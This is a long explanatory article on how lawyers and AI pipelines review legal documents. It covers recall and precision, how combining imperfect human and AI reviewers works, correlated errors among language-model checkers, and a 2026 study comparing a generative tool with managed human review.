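# Human Review of AI Agents' Legal Work: Which Errors Lawyers Catch and Which Machines Catch

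## How AI pipelines review legal documents, and how errors are counted

In document review, lawyers or software examine a collection of documents to decide which ones matter to a lawsuit or investigation, and which ones a party must hand over or may withhold. In the United States, much of this happens during discovery, the stage before trial in which each side can request documents from the other in writing. Lawyers call a document "responsive" if it falls within such a request. Collections can run to millions of files. *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2018) reports that irrelevant documents often outnumber relevant ones ten to one, even after lawyers have narrowed the collection by date, author and search term. *Unlocking the e-discovery TAR blackbox* (2018) cites a RAND finding that review makes up 73 percent of the cost of discovery.

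Law firms have traditionally had first-pass reviewers, often contract lawyers, code each document before a senior lawyer sees it. Some firms now give the first reading to an agentic pipeline, a system in which AI models carry out a chain of steps (plan, search, read, classify, draft, check) with little human input between them. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists coordinating document review and preparing discovery responses among the uses of such systems. They also draft legal memos. A lawyer then checks the result, and how useful that check is depends a good deal on where in the chain it happens and what the lawyer can see at that point.

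### One email's route through a pipeline

Suppose a factory sues the maker of its pumps over leaking seals and requests every document about seal problems that the maker knew of before the sale. Among the maker's 200,000 files is an email from a test engineer to a purchasing manager: "The March batch is weeping again at 80 degrees. Can we go back to the old supplier?" The factory's lawyers want this email, but it contains neither "seal" nor "leak".

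Someone first decides whose mailboxes to collect, over which dates, and often with which search terms. At this point the lawyer sees counts of files and search hits. A search for "seal" and "leak" would miss the engineer's email, and no later step would recover it. Grossman and Cormack complain that quality checks all too often cover only the documents left after this culling, even though the aim is to find the relevant documents in the whole collection.

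If the email survives, a lawyer next writes the criteria, explaining in ordinary language what the dispute is about, who the people are, what counts as responsive and what to do in cases of doubt. The criteria must supply everything particular to the case. Grossman, Cormack and Jason Baron point out in the National Law Review's *Does the LLMperor Have New Clothes?* (2024) that a language model has general knowledge from its training text, but a correct answer about responsiveness depends on names, dates, filings and legal issues that this text does not contain. They also warn that small changes in a prompt's wording can change the answers a great deal. A careful team therefore tries the criteria on a small sample, reads the model's labels next to the documents, and rewrites the criteria. A person has the most influence at this stage, because one added sentence ("'weeping' means a slow leak")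 changes how the model treats every document, but the person sees only the few documents in the sample.

The system then splits the task, because a large collection contains many times more text than a model can take in at once. In November 2025 Above the Law's *The Elephant In The Room For Legal AI Remains Elephantine Document Sets* described a test version of a Thomson Reuters tool that analysed 10,000 documents at a time and left a person to run each group and combine the results. A more autonomous system plans the groups itself, and may also divide the request into issues to pursue separately. It may show the lawyer its plan for approval. Splitting can separate a document from the facts needed to interpret it. A model that reads the engineer's email without the rest of the collection cannot determine that the March batch went into the factory's pumps, unless the criteria or a neighbouring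 document supplies that fact.

Next, a model labels the email and gives a sentence or two of reasons, with a quotation or page reference in support. If the label is "responsive: engineer reports recurring leak before date of sale", the email joins a pile that a lawyer may well read before anything leaves the firm. If the label is "not responsive: routine correspondence about suppliers", the email joins perhaps 190,000 others, and no one will read it or the model's reasons unless a random sample happens to include it.

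A later step gathers the documents marked as important and summarises them, or drafts a memo on what the pump maker knew and when. The lawyer who checks the memo sees finished prose with links to sources. The National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026), an article by the legal software vendor Filevine, recommends that every claim in such a draft link to its source document and that lawyers not use output without a link. It also recommends a "reasoning log", which records each step the system took, and a rule that nothing goes to a client, an opponent or a court until a person releases it. The advice is sensible, though Filevine sells such products. But links lead only to documents that the pipeline used. In the bad case above, the memo doesn't mention the engineer's email, so it has no link to it. The log may well record the decision to set the email aside,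 but finding that entry among 200,000 is another document review problem.

Commercial systems, including Syllo, arrange the steps differently, but in most of them, the later a person starts reviewing, the more the earlier steps have already filtered what that person sees.

### How this differs from older methods

In manual review, a person reads every document in the narrowed collection. A more senior reviewer usually re-reads some of them, though Grossman and Cormack note that the first reader's coding is final for the vast majority of documents.

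In technology-assisted review (TAR), software sorts or ranks documents using lawyers' decisions on some of them. A federal court in New York approved it in 2012 for appropriate cases. In the earlier form, lawyers code a training set, and the software identifies words and other features that tend to occur in the responsive documents, then labels or ranks the rest. In active learning, the software selects the documents that lawyers code next. In the continuous version, which Grossman and Cormack developed and advocate, the software repeatedly presents the documents most likely to be responsive, a lawyer codes them, and the software updates the ranking after each round. Under one of their stopping rules, review ends when lawyers have coded 1,000 more documents as not responsive than as responsive. By then, a person has read every document that the software would count as responsive.

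The generative tools follow written instructions where TAR learns from coded examples. With TAR, nobody needs to think of the word "weeping" in advance. Once a lawyer has coded a few such emails as responsive, the software ranks similar ones higher. With a generative tool, the model may connect weeping with leaking without any examples at all, because it has met the word in its training, but if the lawyer forgets to mention a whole category of relevant material, no stream of coding decisions comes along to correct the omission. Errors therefore enter differently. A TAR system spreads a lawyer's inconsistent coding across the collection, and a generative one spreads a badly drafted instruction. (The boundary is not absolute. Engineers can also fine-tune a language model on coded documents, which Grossman, Cormack and Baron regard as supervised learning of the older sort.)

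### Recall, precision and elusion

Results are measured the same way whether a person or a machine reviews the documents. Suppose a collection of 1,000 documents contains 100 responsive ones, and the reviewer marks 120 as responsive, 80 of them correctly.

| | Actually responsive | Actually not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Set aside | 20 | 860 | 880 |
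| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents are responsive, and a review marks 120 as responsive, 80 of them correctly, and sets aside the other 880. Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the review finds, in this case 80 of 100 (80 percent). Precision is the share of documents marked responsive that are responsive, in this case 80 of 120 (67 percent). Elusion is the share of set-aside documents that are responsive, in this case 20 of 880 (2.3 percent).

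None of these measures means much alone. If 10 percent of documents are responsive, a reviewer who marks everything responsive achieves perfect recall but only 10 percent precision. Elusion is the easiest to misread because it depends heavily on how rare responsive documents are. If a collection of 100,000 documents contains 100 responsive ones and the review finds none of them, elusion is 0.1 percent, which looks excellent even though recall is zero.

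In a real case the team doesn't know how many documents are responsive, so it has to estimate. One common method is to draw a random sample from the set-aside pile and have a lawyer read it. With the numbers above, a sample of 200 would contain four or five responsive documents on average, but could easily contain two or seven. Two would suggest about 9 missed documents in the whole pile and a recall of 90 percent, while seven would suggest about 31 missed and a recall of 72 percent. A single small sample can therefore easily make a review look better or worse than it was.

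People who know how a document was coded earlier tend to lean towards that decision. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it deserves. Grossman, Cormack and Baron commend the protocol that a court ordered in 2018 in the *Broiler Chicken* antitrust litigation. Reviewers coded a sample representing all the documents, including those the software had excluded, without any indication of how each had been treated before.

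In most studies, the "actually responsive" column in the table comes from an expert reviewer, a senior lawyer whose coding of a sample serves as the answer key. But competent lawyers disagree about relevance. Grossman and Cormack estimate from the research literature that if two reviewers each select 100 documents as relevant, they will probably have only about 67 in common, and three reviewers would all agree on about 45. If the first reviewer's choices are the answer key, an equally able second reviewer scores about 67 percent on both recall and precision. So when a study reports that a tool missed 20 of 100 responsive documents, some of the 20 may be documents on which two good lawyers would disagree. The more useful comparisons give the human reviewers and the machine the same test and score both against the same key.

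### Errors that appear in the output and errors that do not

An error of commission is a mistake in the output, such as a document wrongly marked responsive, a misstated holding, or an invented case. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing invented cases since 2023. An error of omission is the absence of something that should be in the output, such as a missed document or a controlling case that the memo leaves out.

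In the worked example, wrongly marked documents are much easier for a lawyer to find than missed ones. The 40 wrongly marked documents are in a pile of 120, so a lawyer reading that pile finds one in every three documents. The 20 missed documents are among the 880 set aside, so the lawyer must read 44 documents on average to find each one. In real collections, the set-aside pile is far larger, and the difference is usually much greater.

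In document review, a team can estimate its omissions because the collection is finite. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's court rules on AI by an author at the state's Appellate Division, argues that omissions from a generated memo can't be estimated this way. The memo is a single piece of writing, not a sample from a fixed population, and recall can't be computed without a list of everything the memo should have contained. Williams concludes that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was supposed to do, and that reading the output cannot discharge the lawyer's duty "even in principle".

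A specialist who reads a memo on a familiar question will often notice that the leading case is missing. But this check relies on what the specialist already knows, so it fails when the reader doesn't know the answer, which is when a memo is most useful. A second lawyer can also look for omissions by redoing part of the work, such as running one independent search or reading one custodian's mailbox from scratch, and comparing the results. Omissions are easier to check for in a memo written from a closed set of case documents than in one on the law at large, because someone can sample the set for important documents that the draft left out.

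Williams also distinguishes between how often a tool fails, how severe the failures are, and how likely someone is to catch them before they do harm, which discussions of legal AI often conflate. Recall and precision measure only how often a tool fails. The likelihood of catching a failure depends on the checker and the working arrangement as much as on the tool, and researchers can measure it directly as the share of incorrect outputs that reviewers reject. The share of correct outputs that reviewers accept matters too, because a lawyer who rejects everything catches every error but saves no work. According to Williams, existing studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools failed at particular dates, and hardly address severity or detection.

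### Who answers for the result

Lawyers are responsible for supervising AI work under rules that mostly predate the technology. The American Bar Association's Model Rules, which states adapt into their own binding rules, require managing and supervising lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that other lawyers (Rule 5.1) and nonlawyer assistants (Rule 5.3) meet professional obligations. In July 2024 the association applied these and other rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. The opinion requires firms to set clear policies and train their people, and it extends the supervisory duty to outside AI providers. How much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task, and a lawyer may check less where earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results. *ABA Formal Opinion 512 (2024)*, a guide by the legal software vendor Vaquill AI, repeats an example from the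 opinion in which a lawyer compares a tool's contract summaries with the originals on a smaller set and finds them accurate. That lawyer may not need to review every contract by hand. Reading the originals lets the lawyer see what the summaries left out, which reading the summaries alone would not show.

State authorities added much guidance in 2026 without changing that basic position. California's new guidance expressly covers agentic systems and calls for more oversight as a system's autonomy grows. Lawyers there must not let such a system make substantive legal determinations without meaningful supervision and review. Authorities differ over what the lawyer supervises. California's ethics committee holds that the duty of competence itself requires lawyers to supervise "technological agents". The Washington State Bar Association's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client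 Intake* (2026) explains that the Oregon opinion applies Rule 5.3 to the company that provides the agent and does not treat the agent as an assistant. The National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026) reports that Alabama's bar presents its opinion as an application of existing duties.

In discovery, a lawyer must also sign every response to a discovery request, under part (g) of *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*. The signature certifies, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge "formed after a reasonable inquiry", that the response is consistent with the rules and justified under existing law, among other things, as a federal court in New York set out in *Taylor v. Trigeno*. It does not certify that the response is complete. The words "complete and correct" apply to the initial disclosures that parties owe each other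 without any request, and McConnell (2019), writing on a blog about drug and device litigation, objects to opponents who try to stretch them to cover responses. Rule 26 changed on 1 December 2025, but Bloomberg Government's *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take Note* (2025) describes that month's discovery amendments as concerning claims of privilege, and the reasonable-inquiry standard remains. That standard does not require a particular level of recall, and the Duke guidelines say that no standard level of accuracy makes a review sufficient, for TAR or for any other method.

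The newest rules are most specific about errors of commission. New York's Part 161, in force since 1 June 2026, offers judges a model rule requiring anyone who files a document to carefully review AI-assisted work and independently ensure that it contains no fabricated cases or statutes. California's governor signed a statute on 30 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI, requires them to take reasonable steps to verify its output, and bars from court filings any citation that a responsible lawyer has not personally verified. The section containing the citation rule does not apply to discovery responses. For those, a California lawyer has the general duty to verify "accuracy", but the statute does not specify how to do so for 190,000 decisions to set a document aside.

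## When two imperfect reviewers catch more than one

A lawyer who checks an AI pipeline's work is a second imperfect reviewer. How much the two find together depends on how good each one is, whether they miss the same documents, and whose decision stands when they disagree.

Suppose a collection of 1,000 documents contains 100 responsive ones (all figures here are invented). A lawyer reading the whole collection finds 70 of them, and a tool finds 85. The lawyer also marks 60 irrelevant documents as responsive, and the tool marks 200. Suppose for now that they never mark the same irrelevant document.

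### Three ways to combine the decisions

If a team treats a document as responsive when either the lawyer or the tool flags it, the review loses only the documents that both miss. If the misses are independent, the tool does as well on the documents the lawyer missed as on any others. It then misses 15 percent of the lawyer's 30, or 4.5 documents on average, and combined recall is 95.5 percent. But the misses may not be independent. If all 15 of the tool's misses are among the lawyer's 30, the lawyer adds nothing and recall stays at 85 percent. If the two never miss the same document, recall is 100 percent.

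Alternatively, the lawyer must confirm whatever the tool picks, so a document counts as found only if both recognise it. If their misses are independent, recall is 70 percent of 85 percent, or 59.5 percent. It can't rise above 70 percent, which is what the lawyer would have found alone. If the two never miss the same document, which is the best case for the either-flags rule but the worst for this one, all 45 misses count against the review and recall falls to 55 percent.

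A lawyer can adopt this second arrangement without noticing. One who reads only the documents the tool marked responsive, and removes those that look wrong, is applying the confirmation rule even if the protocol calls it something else. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, call this "filtered" review. In the litigation documents they analysed, the first-pass reviewers had rejected 34 percent of what the expert considered responsive, so with those reviewers as the filter, even a perfect tool would have yielded at most 66 percent of the responsive documents. The invented 70 percent, however, describes a lawyer reading unaided. One who sees the tool's label and reasons may agree with it more often, which keeps some responsive documents that would otherwise be rejected but also lets more false alarms through.

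A third person could settle the disagreements. If the lawyer's and the tool's errors are independent, both find 59.5 percent of the responsive documents, they disagree on 36 percent, and both miss 4.5 percent, which the third person never sees. If that person settles a share q of the disagreements correctly, recall is 59.5 + 36q percent. Deciding by coin toss gives 77.5 percent, which is worse than the tool's 85 percent alone. The third person must be right about 71 percent of the time to match the tool, and being right 80 percent of the time raises recall to 88.3 percent. That may be harder than it sounds, because good lawyers would often disagree about the same documents.

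Raising recall usually lowers precision. The either-flags rule keeps every false alarm from both reviewers, 260 in all, so only about 27 percent of the documents it selects are responsive.

| Arrangement | Responsive documents found | False alarms | Precision | Misses plus false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer alone | 70 | 60 | 54% | 90 |
| Tool alone | 85 | 200 | 30% | 215 |
| Either may flag | 95.5 | 260 | 27% | 264.5 |
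| Lawyer must confirm | 59.5 | 0 | 100% | 40.5 |
| Third person, right in 80% of splits | 88.3 | 52 | 63% | 63.7 |

The confirmation rule has perfect precision only because of the assumption that the two reviewers never wrongly flag the same document. If all 60 of the lawyer's false alarms were also among the tool's 200, the confirmation rule would wrongly flag those 60 documents and its precision would fall to about 50 percent. The precision of the either-flags rule would rise slightly, to 32 percent.

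The either-flags rule gives 95.5 percent only if the lawyer reads the whole collection, which is the work the firm bought the tool to avoid. A firm can get part of the gain by having the lawyer read only the set-aside documents with the lowest confidence scores. But this depends on how well those scores predict the tool's errors, and it does nothing about documents that the tool rejected with high confidence. The third person reads only the documents in dispute, 296 in this example (36 responsive and 260 irrelevant), but someone must first read everything to find the disagreements.

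### When both miss the same documents

Statisticians describe the dependence between two reviewers' misses with a correlation, r. It is zero when the misses are independent and positive when the two tend to miss the same documents. If the lawyer misses a share m1 of the responsive documents and the tool misses a share m2, the chance that both miss a given one is

m1·m2 + r·√(m1(1 − m1)·m2(1 − m2))

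With m1 = 0.30 and m2 = 0.15, the first term is 0.045 and the square root is about 0.164. A correlation of 0.3 therefore adds about 0.049, the two miss 9.4 documents together instead of 4.5, and combined recall falls from 95.5 to about 90.6 percent. The lawyer's contribution on top of the tool has dropped from 10.5 documents to 5.6. (Because the two miss different numbers of documents, r can't reach 1 here. It tops out at about 0.64, where the lawyer has missed everything the tool missed.)

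The most common reason two reviewers miss the same documents is that some documents are hard for everybody. Suppose 80 of the 100 responsive documents are easy and 20 are hard, perhaps because they are badly scanned or very short. The lawyer misses 20 percent of the easy ones and 70 percent of the hard ones, or 30 in total. The tool misses 5 percent of the easy ones and 55 percent of the hard ones, or 15 in total. Even if neither influences the other, they will both miss 8.5 documents on average, nearly all of them hard, and combined recall is 91.5 percent. The correlation between their misses is about 0.24, and it arises only because the documents differ in difficulty.

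Shared instructions have the same effect but are harder to notice. In the pump case, the lawyers who write the criteria for the model probably also write the briefing for the human reviewers. If both documents describe correspondence with suppliers as routine, both reviewers may set aside the engineer's email about the weeping March batch, and anyone rereading it under the same briefing would set it aside again. Documents that a search term removed before the review are an extreme case, since both reviewers are certain to miss them.

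A tool can also learn to miss what the people it works with miss. If reviewers consistently code a category of document as not responsive, a TAR system trained on their decisions will learn to rank that category low. This applies much more to consistent mistakes than to slips of attention, which follow no pattern for the software to learn. Cormack and Grossman trained a system on 2,000 of the first-pass reviewers' decisions and found that, at the cut-off the system set automatically, its coding matched the expert's somewhat more closely than the reviewers' did. A tool trained on a team's coding therefore need not repeat all of the team's errors, but the ones it does repeat are those the team is least likely to notice.

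Correlation also affects which second reader helps most. If the original lawyer is joined by another who also finds 70 documents, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the pair finds 80.5 under the either-flags rule. If the lawyer is instead paired with a tool that finds only 60, but whose misses are independent of the lawyer's, the pair finds 88. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had 145 people and several neural networks label distorted photographs, then estimated the correlation between the confidence of any two classifiers. It was about 0.7 between two people, 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks, and only about 0.4 between a person and a network. A network less accurate than a person could therefore improve that person's result more than a second person would. These correlations are for confidence in labelling photographs, so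 they can't be put directly into the formula above. A language model trained on what people write may also differ less from lawyers than a 2022 image classifier differs from people looking at photographs.

### Why the overlap gives false comfort

When two reviewers have worked separately, a method called capture-recapture estimates the total number of responsive documents from how much their finds overlap. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many fish in the next catch are marked. For document review, the estimate is the number of responsive documents the first reviewer found times the number the second found, divided by the number both found.

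If the lawyer and the tool found 59.5 of the same documents, as independence implies, the estimate is 70 × 85 / 59.5 = 100, which is correct. If they overlap on 65 instead, they have found 70 + 85 − 65 = 90 documents together, and the estimate is 70 × 85 / 65, or about 91.5. The team would then believe it had missed one or two documents when it had missed ten.

The error comes from treating the lawyer's finds as a fair sample of all responsive documents. The tool found 65 of the lawyer's 70, or 93 percent, and the method takes that as the tool's recall. But the lawyer's finds lean towards easy documents, and on the 30 that the lawyer missed, the tool found only 20. A high overlap can mean that two reviewers have found nearly everything, or that they have the same blind spots, and the overlap alone can't distinguish the two. The correlation needed to produce this result is only about 0.34.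 (The estimate can err in the other direction as well. With an overlap of 55, the pair has found all 100 documents, and the method suggests that about eight are still missing.)

Sampling the documents that both reviewers rejected avoids the need to assume that their errors are independent. In this example there are 650 such documents, ten of which are responsive. A small sample still gives a noisy estimate, but it doesn't systematically make the review look better than it was, provided that the person reading the sample can recognise the responsive documents that were missed. The original lawyer is a poor choice for this because they already missed all ten.

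### What complementarity means, and what it requires

Complementarity is the condition in which human and machine together do better than the better of the two alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, write it as a pair of inequalities. Let X be the correct answer, H the person's own judgment, A the AI's and F the final decision. Then complementarity requires

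Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X) and Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X)

The first inequality alone is much easier to satisfy. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that a person whose AI is more accurate can satisfy it by always following the AI, which raises the question of why the person is needed. Steyvers and colleagues define "complementary" differently again, as a mixed pair that beats both a pair of people and a pair of machines. That is the right comparison for a firm choosing a second reader, but it doesn't show whether the firm needs one.

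The definition also leaves open what counts as better, and for document review the choice of measure can reverse the result. A claim that a lawyer and a tool "work better together" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure. Judged by recall, the either-flags rule in the table is complementary and the confirmation rule does very badly. Judged by plain accuracy, which counts misses and false alarms equally, the confirmation rule makes 40.5 errors where the better individual makes 90, and the either-flags rule does worse than either reviewer alone. A party worried about a court finding that it withheld evidence will care mostly about misses. If the danger is handing privileged letters to an opponent, a wrong release may matter far more than a wrong withholding.

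Campagner and colleagues give an exact condition for complementarity when performance is measured by plain accuracy. They assume that whenever the person and the AI agree, the final decision is their shared answer. Complementarity then occurs if and only if the person is right more often than wrong when the decision follows the person over the AI, and the AI is right more often than wrong when the decision follows the AI over the person. If one of them is more accurate overall, it is enough to check the decisions that follow the other. In the table, the lawyer makes fewer errors than the tool, so only the cases where the third person sides with the tool need checking. The tool is right in 68 of about 110 such cases, so the final decisions contain fewer errors than the lawyer's or the tool's alone.

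They also applied the condition to seven medical datasets, several with simulated AI advice, and found complementarity in three. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and when the clinicians overruled it, they were wrong more often than right. In one of these four, radiologists reading knee scans kept their own answer over the AI's in 440 cases and were right in 202 of them.

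An earlier analysis explains where good overrides could come from. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide cases into types and assume that, within each type, the combined error lies somewhere between the person's and the algorithm's. Complementarity is then impossible if one of the two is at least as good in every type, and also if the final decision gives the person the same weight everywhere. When the algorithm has the lower average error, the exact condition is

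(H − A)·E[w] < Cov(w, δa − δh)

Here H and A are the average errors of the person and the algorithm, w is the weight the decision gives the person in each type of case, and δa and δh are how far the algorithm's and the person's errors in that type lie above or below their own averages. The left side is the error added by giving weight to the less accurate party. The right side measures how well w follows the cases in which the algorithm does unusually badly compared with the person.

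One of their examples has a doctor and an algorithm grading the severity of a disease in two equally common types of patient. The doctor is off by 1.15 grades on the first type and 0.35 on the second, and the algorithm by 0.2 and 0.8. The doctor's opinion gets a weight of 0.25 on the first type and 0.75 on the second. The left side is then 0.125 and the right side 0.175, and the combined error of 0.45 is lower than both the doctor's average of 0.75 and the algorithm's of 0.5. If the doctor's errors are instead 1 and 0.5 and the algorithm's 0.35 and 0.65, the averages don't change, but the right side falls to 0.1 and the combination does slightly worse than the algorithm alone. The doctor weighs the advice the same way in both cases, but in the second the doctor's errors are too similar to the algorithm's for the combination to help.

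They also show that complementarity is possible even when errors correlate, as long as the gap between person and tool varies enough across types of case. But a complementary system can't improve on the unaided person in every type. In document review, a combination that beats both lawyer and tool overall may still be worse than the lawyer alone on, say, engineers' shorthand, and a single document of that kind can decide a case.

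A firm can't avoid this measurement by choosing a sensible rule in advance, such as trusting whichever reviewer is more confident, as Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They assume that each reviewer's confidence is accurate, so that 80 percent of the documents it rates as 80 percent likely to be responsive are responsive. Even then, any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a decision will in some settings do worse than the less accurate reviewer, unless it always follows the same reviewer except when the other is completely certain. This is because one reviewer's 80 percent may no longer mean 80 percent once the other has disagreed. To combine the two reliably in any other way, a firm needs their judgments to be independent or needs to know how their errors are related. It can learn how they are related by having the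 lawyer and the tool code the same random sample without seeing each other's answers, and having a senior lawyer decide every document in it.

It is hard for a reviewer and an AI tool to judge independently when both read the same email. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, model a person who treats the AI's recommendation as new evidence, although it rests partly on facts the person has already considered, and so counts those facts twice. When their information overlaps moderately, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse than they would be without AI. When the overlap is high, assistance is never the best arrangement, and either the person or the AI should decide alone. This is a mathematical model, not an observation of lawyers, but the mistake is easy to make. A reviewer who is leaning towards "not responsive" and sees the tool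 give the same answer for the same reason may feel much surer despite having learned very little.

### Why a second AI checker may add little

In many pipelines, another model, or the same one with different instructions, checks the first one's work. By the formula above, a second tool that also finds 85 of the 100 documents would raise recall to 97.75 percent if its misses were independent of the first tool's, but several recent measurements suggest that they would not be.

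*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions given to 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random guessing among the wrong answers would produce a match a third of the time. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

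That last pattern has persisted in newer systems. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, to judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected if their errors were independent. At a correlation of 0.56, the formula gives two tools that each find 85 documents a combined recall of 90.6 percent, compared with 97.75 percent for independent errors. One such tool paired with the lawyer who finds only 70 documents reaches the same 90.6 percent at a correlation of 0.3. Choosing the better answer is a different task from deciding whether a document is responsive, so the 0.56 figure is only a guide to the likely size of the problem.

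Adding more checkers helps only up to a limit when their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 human annotators as the answer key. The average error correlation was 0.39. A standard formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), converts n votes with correlation r into an equivalent number of independent votes, which is about 2.2 for these nine models. Adding more models at the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel.

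Item difficulty, which Kohli measured by how much the human annotators disagreed, accounted for only about 7 percent of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset, or 13.5 percent with a finer division of difficulty. Models apparently share mistakes on items that people don't find especially confusing. This is mildly encouraging for law firms, since it suggests that a person may catch some of what a whole panel of models gets wrong.

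Two versions of one model are likely to make even more similar errors than two different models. Hossain and colleagues trained the same small open model twice, changing only the random starting point. The two versions' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and the second version added the equivalent of about a tenth of an independent judge. A checker that shares the first model's criteria as well as its training is even less independent of it.

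One finding does favour a separate checking step over asking a model to reread its own draft. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often fix an error when it comes from somebody else but leave the same error in their own output, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5 percent. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), that average covers fourteen open-source models, and appending the word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89 percent. So presenting a memo to the checker as another author's work may well help it find misstatements. This is less likely to help if the model set a document aside because it didn't understand it, since a fresh copy of the model won't understand the document either.

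Choosing dissimilar models helps somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how much the raw text of 38 models had in common and compared this with the wrong answers they shared on ten other tests. After correction for chance, the most dissimilar pairs shared about half as many wrong answers as the most similar pairs, though still more than chance would produce. But dissimilar models also need to be competent. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to being equivalent to 3.8. Its majority was then right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok on their own.

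*JuryProbe* (2026) instead estimates when a panel of models is likely to accept the same false claim, and sends those unanimous approvals to be checked against evidence. In legal work, that means opening the case a memo cites, or having someone read a document that two models have both set aside.

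## The same documents reviewed by lawyers and by a generative tool

Two studies from 2010 and 2011 gave good reason to distrust the obvious answer key for comparing lawyers with a tool, which is what a team of lawyers decided after reading every document.

### Why manual review is a poor answer key

*Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) compared manual review with computer classification, using documents from a "second request", the demand for records that US antitrust authorities send to companies planning a merger. Two new teams coded documents that an earlier team had already reviewed. Cormack and Grossman's 2026 reanalysis reports how far the new teams agreed with the old one, alongside results from two later studies. It measures agreement by overlap (the Jaccard index), which is the number of documents that both reviewers mark responsive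 divided by the number that at least one of them marks responsive. The last column below converts each score into the number of documents two reviewers would have in common if each selected 100.

| Who judged the documents | Overlap | In common, out of 100 each |
|---|---|---|
| Original merger review and new team A | 0.163 | 28 |
| Original merger review and new team B | 0.158 | 27 |
| Retired analysts, first assessor and A | 0.295 | 46 |
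| Retired analysts, first assessor and B | 0.350 | 52 |
| One state archivist, twice (legal hold) | 0.806 | 89 |
| The same archivist, twice (public record) | 0.602 | 75 |
| The same archivist, twice (restricted record) | 0.642 | 78 |

If team A had selected as many documents as the original reviewers, it would have scored 28 percent on both recall and precision against the original review. The archivist's results suggest a different kind of limit. When he judged the same documents a second time, about a quarter of his selections changed on two of the three questions.

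In 2011, Grossman and Cormack compared technology-assisted review with exhaustive manual review in the *Richmond Journal of Law & Technology*. They used topics from the 2009 legal track of TREC, a series of text-retrieval trials organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The collection held 569,034 emails, of which between 0.3 and 1.5 percent were relevant to a given topic. The results ranged from 86.5 percent recall with 67.3 percent precision to 69.2 percent recall with 88.4 percent precision. The article's title claims only that technology-assisted review *can* outperform lawyers who read every document, so some software may still do worse than some lawyers.

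Neither study involved a generative tool. The most detailed comparison that does is from June 2026.

### The Redgrave study

The working paper *Generative AI for Complex Document Review* reports the results of two reviews of the same 45,004 documents. Robert Keeling, an electronic discovery specialist and co-managing partner of the law firm Redgrave LLP, ran the reviews and wrote the paper with three colleagues. The documents came from the files of the opioid maker Mallinckrodt, which the University of California, San Francisco keeps in a public archive.

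The firm deliberately made the test hard. Keeling explains in *Results Are In* that a responsive document had to contain evidence that the company had complied with, violated, or recklessly disregarded federal requirements on drug marketing and controlled substances. Mentioning opioids or sales was not enough, so a sales plan for an opioid would not qualify on its own. An email telling staff to ignore a suspicious order presumably would.

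In the human review, 24 reviewers worked with Relativity's active learning software. Cimplifi, a legal services company, ran the review under Redgrave's supervision. According to Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026), the reviewers did not know they were part of a study. They coded 34,409 documents in the order the software chose, and reviewers later coded the remaining 10,595. The managed review took about 1,123 hours over seven business days. That left little time to decide whether an email was evidence of reckless disregard. The average was roughly two minutes per document, or a minute and a half if the hours include the later batch.

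The generative side used aiR for Review, also from Relativity. A lawyer wrote instructions, and the tool labelled every document. *Beyond the Bar*, an earlier paper on the tool, compares such instructions to the protocol that senior lawyers write for human reviewers, which can run from a few pages to dozens. That earlier work used GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Neither Keeling nor Cormack and Grossman name the model behind the 2026 results, and Redgrave has kept its prompts confidential. The tool sorts documents into grades, including "highly responsive", "responsive" and "marginal", and puts some in an "error" category. Redgrave's headline result counts the marginal and error documents as responsive.

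A single subject-matter expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either side's decisions, and marked 73 as responsive.

| | aiR | Managed review with active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (95% interval) | 87.7% (77.9–94.2) | 64.4% (52.3–75.3) |
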